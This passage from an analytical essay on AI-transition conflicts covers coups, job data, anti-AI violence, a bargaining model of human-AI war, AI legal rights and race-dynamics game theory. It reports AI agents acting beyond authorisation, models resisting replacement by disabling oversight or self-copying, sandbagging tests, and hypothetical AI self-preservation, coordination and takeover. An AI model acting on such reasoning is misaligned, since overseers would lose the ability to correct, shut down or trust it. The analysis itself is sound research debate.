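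Shares that belong to each person would be harder to take away, because the property laws protecting them would also protect rich investors. But people can sell shares. In 1992 the Russian government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and a small number of businessmen ended up controlling the most valuable firms. A ban on selling would prevent this, but the public's stake could still shrink relative to the economy, as the landowners' did. If the public owned 20 percent of today's AI companies and those companies later made up a tenth of the economy, the public's stake would be only 2 percent of the economy. Requiring every new company to issue shares to the public would keep the stake from shrinking, but the public would again depend on future governments to enforce the rule.

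Kulveit and colleagues would also tax the revenue AI generates, restrict what AI systems may own, and require human oversight of critical decisions. They regard such limits mainly as stopgaps. Companies would profit from evading them, and countries that gave up the benefits of AI might fall behind countries that did not. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

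Their concern about soldiers suggests the narrower measure of keeping humans in the police, the army and the courts, where a refusal to obey matters most. A very rich country could tolerate less efficient police and courts. Keeping humans in the army is harder, because a government might fear defeat by a rival whose automated forces reacted faster. Agreements between states could reduce that fear, so conflict abroad and repression at home are partly the same problem.

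### Seizure of power by a small group

A government's interests may also differ from those of the people who run it or supply its AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, warns that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. Forethought's summary names the leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try.

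The main political cause, which Kulveit and colleagues describe, is that AI could free leaders from needing many people's obedience. The Soviet plotters of 1991 needed thousands of people to obey them, and too many refused. An AI workforce could be loyal to one leader alone. Forethought adds that developers might build secret loyalties into systems that other people trusted, and that a few people might have exclusive access to AI that could help them take power. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes among military coups, private groups building their own automated forces, and elected leaders using AI to dismantle checks on their power.

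A coup of this kind could kill few people, because the plotters would face little organised resistance. It also wouldn't require mass unemployment. If AI capabilities improved very quickly, a small group could gain a decisive lead before most workers had lost anything, and would then have no reason to compensate them.

Nobody has yet seized a country this way, and the argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattack. If several companies and government agencies had comparable systems, each could help stop the others from seizing power. It is unclear how likely such a seizure is, but the precautions are fairly clear. Legislatures could forbid military AI to obey unlawful orders, independent auditors could check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and no single official or company should control the most capable systems.

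### What AI has done to jobs so far

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, though evidence is growing that AI makes it harder for young people to find a first job. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, uses payroll records from ADP. In the August 2026 revision, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers in less exposed work. A year earlier, the gap was 13 percent.

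The 19 percent figure is the gap in young people's employment between the more exposed occupations and the others, not the share of workers who lost their jobs. According to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*, young people's employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by 10 percent in the others, so about half of the gap reflects growth in the less exposed occupations. Employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not cut their pay. Across all ages, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little or no difference in employment between the most and least exposed jobs.

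The researchers do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) reports that the gap persists when they exclude technology companies and account for rising interest rates. But it narrows when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI spread, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

Studies elsewhere show a similar pattern. In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. But fewer contracts are also ending, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as comparable firms do. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports, citing South Korea's central bank, that the country had 285,000 fewer workers aged 15 to 29 in June 2026 than four years earlier, and that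 94 percent of the decline was in highly exposed industries. Employment of people in their fifties rose by 173,000 in those industries. South Korea's young population is also shrinking, which must account for some of the decline in young workers.

According to the same article, Goldman Sachs found larger losses in US call centres, where employment was 39 percent below its historical trend, though it did not attribute all of the difference to AI.

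In summer 2026, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3 percent said yes, while about 9 percent said AI had helped them win a promotion or similar advancement, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Dixon's work has not been peer reviewed, and people often can't tell why they lost a job. Three percent of the US labour force is about five million people. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people a year, so AI would account for well under a tenth of the total since 2023.

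Dixon's question also can't detect jobs that employers never advertised. People who miss out on a first job this way are especially hard to compensate, because no employer owes them severance pay, and unemployment insurance in the United States generally requires a record of past earnings. They may not know that AI affected them, which makes an organised revolt less likely for now.

### Threats, attacks and protests so far

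Violence against the AI industry is rare, and no documented attack has killed anyone. RANE's *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (September 2025) found only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on targets such as data centres, but predicted that AI would provoke more violence in the coming years.

Two more serious attacks followed in the United States in April 2026. On 6 April someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, while Gibson and his eight-year-old son were asleep. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Four days later, prosecutors allege, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill the people inside. He has pleaded not guilty. Two days after that, according to IBTimes UK's *Suspect Who Threw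 Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance*, someone fired a shot from a car passing Altman's home. Nobody has shown that the incidents were connected.

McCabe (2026) wrote *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. According to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) ("Could anti-AI sentiment become a new source of terrorism?"), McCabe classifies the attacks on Gibson and Altman as terrorism, but finds no link between the attackers and no coordinated campaign, and describes opposition to AI as overwhelmingly peaceful.

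Threats are much more common than attacks. A CNN investigation, relayed in ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI* ("Americans are turning against AI"), found that police in dozens of American communities had responded to threats concerning data centres more than 100 times in a year. Its findings include about 70 cases of alleged threats, intimidation or planned assault, and more than ten bomb threats at construction sites. Almost none led to violence. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that San Francisco police also responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

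Some threats are not serious. South Korean police raided the home of a man who had told the chatbot Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters, apparently as a joke after its answers frustrated him (Digital Journal, *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*, 2026). Other people may make threats because they think peaceful objections are useless. An Illinois man arrested for urging people to shoot those involved in a data-centre project said his town's leaders were not listening. Experts in Combs (2026), *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, likewise argue that calling AI inevitable can make people desperate.

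All this is tiny compared with the Swing riots. If Americans attacked AI targets as often, relative to population, as the rioters attacked farms in England, there would be nearly 80,000 attacks. But the relative calm so far is weak evidence about the future, because AI has not yet taken away most people's income in any large region.

The most serious attacks so far don't seem to have been protests against lost wages either. Gibson's attacker objected to a data centre. According to The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads*, the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told AFP that talk of human extinction, not unemployment, had radicalised Moreno-Gama. Stop AI, a protest group that rejects violence, says he asked on its online forum whether he could discuss violence, and never returned after moderators told him they would ban him for it. Paying displaced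 workers a generous income would not have addressed either grievance.

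## Would humans and AI systems go to war?

In the conflicts discussed so far, people fight other people, and AI is a weapon, a prize or a grievance. AI systems could also become a party to a conflict. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies the bargaining model of war to this possibility. He argues that humans and AI systems would find it harder than two countries would to reach a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting.

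### Three assumptions

Goldstein assumes that AI systems will have goals that conflict with human ones. Developers shape a system's goals indirectly, by rewarding certain behaviour in training, and the system may learn a slightly different goal from the one they intended. Many goals also give a system reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down, since it can't finish a task once it is off.

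He also assumes that the systems can reason strategically, which means predicting what people will do and planning around it, and that they have roughly human-level power. People could easily control a much weaker system, and a much stronger one would risk little in a war.

A war also requires the systems to act together. Goldstein suggests they might begin with strikes at the companies that use them, then pool money, and eventually pay for forces to protect one another. Many copies of one system might not need a government to act together. He adds that AI systems could fight a civil war inside an existing country, and that a weak state would be most vulnerable.

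### The incidents of 2026

Salib and Goldstein judged in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that current systems were too weak for a strategic conflict because their developers could turn them off instantly. The article appeared in June, the month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, one of several incidents that year in which AI agents acted outside their authorisation.

These incidents show that agents can pursue an objective by means nobody approved and can get past barriers that developers expected to hold. This gap between what developers want and what a system does is already causing harm outside the laboratory. An off-switch alone is not enough, because someone has to notice the problem in time to use it.

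But an agent can break rules to complete a task without having any lasting goal of its own, expecting people to attack it, or wanting to control anything afterwards. An agent that gave up success at its task to escape human control later would be better evidence of strategic conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models that learned they would be replaced tried to disable oversight or copy themselves elsewhere, but researchers had designed those situations to test for such behaviour. After the 2026 incidents, developers could still stop the agents and pause further work, so they did not need to bargain with them.

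### Disagreement about strength

In Goldstein's basic example, each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of the resources in dispute. War is then worth 40 percent of the total to each side, and both would prefer any division that gave each of them more than that. As with rival states, though, no division can satisfy both sides if they are too optimistic about their chances. This happens when

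$$(p_H + p_A)(1-d) > 1$$

Here $p_H$ and $p_A$ are the humans' and the AI systems' estimates of their own chances of winning, and $d$ is the share of the resources that war destroys. If $d$ is 20 percent, and humans put their chance at 90 percent while the AI systems put theirs at 50 percent, humans demand at least 72 percent of the resources and the AI systems demand at least 40 percent.

Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree widely about who would win a war, because test scores can't be converted into chances of victory, nobody has fought such a war before, and developers can't reliably read a system's plans from its inner workings. Humans might also be overconfident, because many will keep thinking of AI as a docile tool. A government certain of victory would demand 80 percent of the resources, and could reach a deal only if the AI systems put their own chances of winning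 at 25 percent or less.

Goldstein recognises that two sides can be equally unsure who would win and still agree on the odds. But they may disagree because they weigh the same evidence differently, and both have reason to bluff. An AI system would also have trouble proving its strength, because demonstrating that it could escape would show its developers what to fix.

### Power that keeps growing

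Humans might not trust AI systems to keep an agreement once the AI systems were stronger. Language models have improved fairly predictably with more data and computing power, but some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly improve other AI systems. Some of those abilities may have developed more gradually than they seemed to, because a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers can hide steady progress. Even steady progress could create the same commitment problem as a shift in power between states if it was fast enough. Humans might attack while they still expected to win, and AI systems that expected this might strike first.

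Some agreements would shift power. An AI system would have less bargaining power in the next dispute if it accepted an off-switch, and more if humans let it improve itself. Goldstein compares this with a dispute over strategic high ground, such as the Golan Heights, which gives whoever gets it a military advantage.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make binding promises to one another that humans can't make. If humans could verify such promises, AI systems could also make credible commitments to them, but humans would still have no equally reliable way to bind themselves in return.

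Goldstein's argument also treats AI systems as one side that grows stronger over time. But next year's stronger system may be a replacement with different goals. In that case, a system that expects its developer to replace it is the side losing power, and it has its own reason to attack early or make a deal while it still has something to offer.

### Limits without cities or civilians

Goldstein's remaining cause affects how far a war would escalate. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does best to limit the war if it thinks its opponent is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

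Countries have often created that confidence through limits that both sides could easily recognise. In the Korean War, China and the United States did not attack each other's home territory. Armies may spare enemy cities partly to protect their own, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians. A ban on biological weapons would protect only humans, and an attack on a data centre inside a city could kill thousands of people. Without shared limits, neither side has much reason to expect restraint.

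However, the lack of limits also makes starting a war less attractive, so it could make war less likely but much worse if it happened. The two sides might also agree on new limits, such as not attacking the power stations that both would need.

### Takeover without war

Goldstein's model does not apply to AI systems that are far stronger than humans. He compares such systems to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side risks almost nothing by fighting. If an AI system had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent of the resources, it could expect to get about 98 percent by fighting. It would not accept less in a settlement, so even a negotiated peace would leave humans with no more than about 2 percent.

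Such a system might take control of armies, banks and communications before anyone could organise resistance. It might kill very few people, or it might kill everyone too quickly for anyone to fight back. Neither outcome would be a war in Goldstein's sense.

A transition's violence is therefore a poor measure of its cost. A war in which ten million people die but humans win would be far more violent than a takeover in which a few hundred die but an AI system permanently controls everyone else. But the takeover would leave eight billion people with no political power and no way to keep their farmland or energy if the system later tried to take it. It could be the costliest outcome of all, yet it would barely show on a graph of war deaths like de Garis's.

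A loss of human dominance need not be so harmful. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a "peaceful human disempowerment" in which humans lose much of their relative wealth and authority but keep their legal rights and live alongside AI systems. A bloodless takeover would also look peaceful, but people could no longer enforce their rights against a much stronger party.

### Goldstein's remedies

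Goldstein recommends better tests of capabilities that matter in war, and more research into how AI systems work internally. Both are useful even if there is never a risk of war. But a system might deliberately do badly on a test, and accurate measurements would not remove the incentive to attack before a foreseeable shift in power.

Limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting AI systems from improving other AI systems would directly reduce that incentive. It could also keep AI systems from becoming so strong that bargaining no longer matters. This is the most useful of his remedies, but every leading company and country would have to accept it.

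Goldstein suggests making AI systems more like humans to create recognisable limits on war. They might have bodies, separate civilian and military roles, and their own territory, perhaps Antarctica. Another suggestion is to publish a list that matches each human city with a group of computers that humans would destroy if AI systems destroyed that city. These measures would give AI systems more to lose, but a territory with its own data centres would also help them fight. He also wants AI systems to have varied designs so that they can't easily unite, but this is hard to combine with making them all analyse information as humans do.

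AI systems could also become citizens of existing democracies or have a democratic state of their own. Goldstein suggests this because democracies have almost never gone to war with one another. That record covers only human democracies, where nobody can create large numbers of new voters by copying a file. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should have political rights.

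### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein argue that present law makes conflict more likely. An AI system is its owner's property, so a company can delete or retrain it at will. A company will usually want to replace a system that shares 40 percent of its goals with one that shares 80 percent, and the old system has reason to resist. They illustrate the incentives with these payoffs:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems hold back |
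|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| Humans hold back | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a similar choice, in which humans either trust an AI system or try to shut it down first. If the system expects to do at least as well by fighting as by cooperating, the only stable outcome is conflict.

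Salib and Goldstein argue that a promise not to switch AI systems off would do little good, because humans could break it whenever it became inconvenient. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. A court could enforce a contract in which an AI system designed a vaccine in return for computing time, but it could not enforce an agreement not to destroy humanity, since there might be no court left after a breach.

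In their model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. Each side then does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which both sides may still attack if either loses confidence in the other.

Salib and Goldstein do not discount future gains, and say that doing so would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But more trades are not always enough. If each trade had a 0.1 percent chance of being the last, the expected total gain from trading would be only about 3,000, and attacking would again yield more. Their model also keeps the reward for attacking at 5,000 however rich the two sides become, although a richer opponent is a more tempting target.

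Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they can, because an AI system can benefit from trade even if it does every job better. Suppose an hour of computing can produce research worth 100 or do maintenance worth 10. The system gains by paying a person to do the maintenance and using the hour for research, unless the energy needed to keep that person alive would be worth more if it powered research. They accept that trade would then end. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about cooperation between such unequal parties.

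Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. *The case for AI property rights* adds that AI systems with property would have reason to protect the legal system that secured it. But an AI system that could defend its property without courts would have much less reason to protect that system.

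### Whether rights would speed up the shift in power

AI systems could use their earnings to buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Even *Consider granting AIs freedom*, which explores giving AI systems many of the rights of adult humans, concedes that granting such rights in response to signs of misalignment appears risky. Salib and Goldstein reply that conflict is practically certain in their model if AI systems have no rights, so at worst rights would delay it. They acknowledge that after a delay, humans could be unable to win a war they might have won earlier.

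Suppose humans would lose an early conflict half the time, and giving AI systems rights would prevent any conflict unless the systems became too strong to resist. If an early conflict is certain without rights, granting them makes humans safer as long as the chance of the systems becoming that strong is below 50 percent. If the chance of an early conflict without rights is only 20 percent, the chance of the systems becoming that strong must be below 10 percent. The case for rights therefore depends heavily on the assumption that conflict is the default.

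To limit the danger, Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They would also ban AI systems from investing in weapons or political influence, with severe penalties for violations. If AI systems are already too strong for such rules to matter, Salib and Goldstein say, humans will die whether or not they grant the systems rights.

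Advocates of AI rights disagree about how much control humans should keep. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI system inalienable ownership of its computing resources and its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts could balance AI rights against human rights, which would keep emergency shutdown possible.

Salib and Goldstein want to grant AI systems rights while they are still weak, to show that humans intend to cooperate. They think this is fairly safe because people would override the rights after a serious attack. But AI systems have less reason to rely on rights that people can easily override. Requiring an independent court to approve each shutdown might reassure both sides, though a system that could copy itself abroad might do so before the hearing.

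## Why a path that everyone prefers may not be taken

Limits on how fast AI capabilities grow would ease several of the conflicts described so far, but companies and countries may fail to agree on limits even if they all want them. Much of the harm from the transition would then occur even though an agreement could have prevented it.

### Vinge's argument against a ban

Vinge concluded in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", since a ban would let someone else get there first. He applied the same reasoning to safety rules built into a superhuman machine. Rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions.

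The argument works well against a ban by one country. A ban that every capable country obeyed would leave nobody else to reach the singularity first, so Vinge also needs to show that such a ban would break down. He appeals to humans' natural competitiveness, but competitors often accept rules that limit how they may win. Whether they follow them depends on what each would gain by breaking them and whether the others would notice.

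### Alexander's multipolar traps

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander described a general form of the problem, which he called a multipolar trap. Competitors can each gain an edge by sacrificing something they all value. Once one does, the others have to follow or lose, and eventually everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead. Alexander used Moloch, an ancient god who appears in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", to answer a question quoted in Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*: "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" He blamed Moloch to make the point that no one is in charge and nobody perpetuates the system on purpose.

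In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn \$1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm \$1 a month, and a filter that removes it costs \$300 a month. If all the farmers use filters, each earns \$700. But a farmer who switches off the filter saves \$300 and loses only \$1, whatever the others do. If all the farmers reason this way, they all earn nothing.

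Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits and coordination have kept such traps from destroying everything people value. A very profitable business can afford to treat its workers well, and even a harsh employer has to let them sleep. He expects technology to weaken all three restraints. He fears, among other outcomes, a superintelligence that pursues some random goal at the expense of everything else.

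Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that kindness would win if they were only 95 percent selfish. If that means valuing a stranger's dollar at 5 cents, it wouldn't save the lake. A farmer who pollutes gains \$299 and costs the other 999 farmers \$999 in total, which the polluter would count as only about \$50. To stop polluting, the farmer would have to value a stranger's dollar at about 30 cents. A little altruism could matter more in an AI race, where a disaster might harm billions of people.

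In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz counts fourteen traps in Alexander's essay. The list shows that such traps are common, but not how often people escape them. Many real lakes have pollution rules and someone to enforce them, but governments racing to build AI have no higher authority that could enforce rules on them.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formally models the trade-off between speed and safety. In the model, $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

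A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, $1-e$ if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ measures enmity between teams. If $e$ is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose enmity is 1 and all the teams know that the leader's capability is 0.3 above the next team's. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. The second team would then have nearly a 20 percent chance of success, whereas it would gain nothing if the leader won. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, so that the second team could not overtake it even by abandoning all precautions. The leader still wins, but with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

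When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each has to guess. Cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case the cut only adds danger. The gain and the loss balance when

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

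or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to the case where $\mu$ is 2, which means that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as half the largest possible difference in capability.

| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
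|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them make a disaster more likely, and, surprisingly, so does more information. Two teams that know nothing about their positions in the race take every precaution, because a cut in safety would probably not change who wins. If they learn that they are nearly tied, a small cut decides the race, so each has reason to cut more than the other. If they learn that one is far ahead, the leader can keep every precaution, but both teams were already taking them all, so the information doesn't make them safer.

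The pattern has exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own, though teams that know no capabilities, including their own, are always safest in this model. More teams can also slightly reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and $\mu$ is 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

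These figures are not forecasts of real disasters, because nobody knows the value of $\mu$ and teams in the model can never stop, wait or sign an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues note that friendlier teams could agree to stop racing, and that secrecy reduces risk in the model but can prevent teams from building the trust they would need to agree.

### Later models

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a preliminary model of two states whose technical knowledge grows over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can wait, use a more powerful version of the technology, or use a safer version that it understands better.

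In this model, a race can be more dangerous when one state is moderately behind than when the race is close. A state that is hopelessly behind has little reason to cut corners, because it would lose anyway. But a capable state that is moderately behind and very hostile to the leader may gamble because that is its only chance of winning, which can push the leader to take more risk too. Such a race becomes safer if the laggard catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links falling behind to unsafe choices.

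Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a state uses a version of the technology with a 5 percent chance of disaster because a more powerful version has a 20 percent chance. If research halves the danger of the powerful version, the state may switch to it, raising the risk from 5 to 10 percent. If research cut the danger to 2 percent, switching would make everyone safer. The harmful effect of research is weaker between bitter enemies, who might have used the more dangerous version anyway, but greater enmity never reduces the risk of disaster in their model.

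*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies another reason for haste. If ruin would mean a loss of $D$ for each of two states, the total loss is $2D$, but each state considers only its own loss. Both therefore deploy AI too early, even if they fully understand the danger to themselves. Racing remains rational under a range of conditions that the paper calls a "suicide region". This region disappears if the winner has to share enough of the prize, for example through a windfall clause that promises part of the gains to others.

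In all these models, a race is safer when the difference between winning and losing is smaller. In the table above, halving the enmity between two fully informed teams cuts the chance of disaster from 42 to 23 percent. Competitors could narrow the difference by promising to share the prize, but the winner would have to keep that promise after the race, when it no longer needed the losers' cooperation. A rising power's promise to be generous has the same commitment problem.

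### Two games

Whether two states can agree not to race depends on how each ranks four outcomes. The table gives the value of each outcome to state A in two games. In both games, the values for its rival are the same with the roles reversed.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 4 |
| A races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| A restrains itself alone | 1 | 1 |

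In the prisoner's dilemma, state A gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. A does better by racing in either case, and so does its rival. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Trust alone doesn't help, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back would still race.

The trust dilemma exchanges the two highest values. If A expects its rival to hold back, it now does better to hold back too. It would race only out of fear. Let $q$ be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is better for A if

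$$4q + 1(1-q) > 3q + 2(1-q)$$

If a state thinks the other will show restraint with probability $q$, its expected payoff is $1 + 3q$ from restraint and $2 + q$ from racing, so restraint is the better choice when $q$ is more than one half. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, since neither state gains by changing course alone. Two states that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore still end up racing because each thinks the other will probably race.

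The threshold of one half depends on the numbers. In general it is

$$q^* = \frac{m}{m+g}$$

where $m$ is what A loses by holding back while its rival races, compared with racing too, and $g$ is what A gains from mutual restraint over racing alone. Both are 1 in the table. If A expected a rival that raced alone to conquer it, and valued that outcome at −10 instead of 1, $m$ would rise to 12 and the threshold to 92 percent. The states would still be in a trust dilemma, but they would need nearly complete confidence in each other to escape a race.

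### Which game is AI development?

The two games differ in whether a state would rather race alone or have both sides hold back. A mutual race is bad in both games, so evidence that it would be terrible doesn't show which one the states are playing.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that the usual case for racing treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. It disputes this because racing increases several risks and makes rivals more likely to race. RAND researchers have explored both views. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, though the outcome in their model can vary with beliefs about the costs and about how soon AGI will arrive. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared existential risks to a race could create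 conditions for cooperation.

Some people may see no dilemma because they think the risk is low. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* models a game in which two players who always choose safe development each expect a total payoff of 59. If both always choose unsafe development, each expects 68 multiplied by the chance that accumulated risk doesn't ruin them. Mutual safety is better only if the chance of ruin is above about 13 percent. A leader who puts it at 5 percent would expect both sides to gain from racing and would have no reason to want an agreement.

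In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be before states preferred to pause. In their main example, a safe victory is worth 1 to a state, a safe defeat is worth 0, and a loss of control is worth $-C$. They assume that pausing removes all the danger and that a state that wins by racing loses control of its AI 15 percent of the time, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

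If two evenly matched states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, and one races while the other pauses, the racing state's chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 percent. According to the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma if $C$ is below 1.6 and in a trust dilemma if it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each state does better to pause even if its rival races. If they are less sure that superintelligence is possible, the boundaries fall to 0.8 and 2.2. But if racing carries a 5 percent risk instead of 15, a trust dilemma begins only when $C$ reaches 2.9.

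Most people would consider human extinction far more than nine times as bad as losing a geopolitical contest, so a leader who shared that view and believed the risk was 15 percent should pause even without an agreement. Leaders who race must therefore expect a much lower risk, give the harm less weight, or think defeat would be almost as bad as extinction. In this model, a leader who thinks defeat and extinction are equally bad sets $C$ at 0 and is in a prisoner's dilemma.

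The best choices also change when one state is ahead. Suppose $C$ is 2 and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader then does best to pause whatever its rival does, but the laggard does best to race. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". It suggests that a rival might keep racing even if the leading country pauses and a loss of control would ruin both.

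### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs that lead a government to race also make racing self-defeating. The title refers to proposals for an American crash programme like the one that built the first atomic bomb. Supporters of such a programme have to believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that rival governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves.

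If rivals understand what superintelligence could do, they will see an American project to build it as a threat to their survival and may attack it, steal its results or speed up their own. A large American lead would make an attack more tempting, while a small one might reassure rivals that they could still win but would leave the United States no spare time for safety. Complete secrecy would avoid both problems, but the project's data centres, power supplies and staff would probably reveal it.

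The same belief implies that losing control of the AI would be more dangerous, because an AI that could defeat every army on Earth would be extremely hard to stop. It would probably have to improve very quickly to give its owner such an advantage, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Rapid improvement would leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of the AI would have a decisive advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and voters, so an American victory could end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to defend.

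These dangers threaten a state that races alone as well as two that race together, so Katzke and Futerman consider the situation a trust dilemma. They value mutual restraint at 10 and a mutual race at 1. Their table seems to swap the other two values, since it gives 2 for restraint alone and 0 for racing alone, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did. With those values switched back, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also restrain itself is greater than one in nine. The threshold is low because they think states would gain a lot from mutual restraint, but they present the numbers only as an illustration.

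Another example is less encouraging. Suppose the United States expects a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. Suppose it also considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned only with its own survival would build superintelligence, despite the danger to everyone. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 percent would reverse that choice.

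Supporters of racing reply that the leader can stay in control and win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine", which holds that automated research would turn even a small lead into one that nobody could close. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal. It would promise to stay out of China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for limits on its spread. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei similarly hoped that a coalition of democracies could turn its lead in AI into a lasting advantage.

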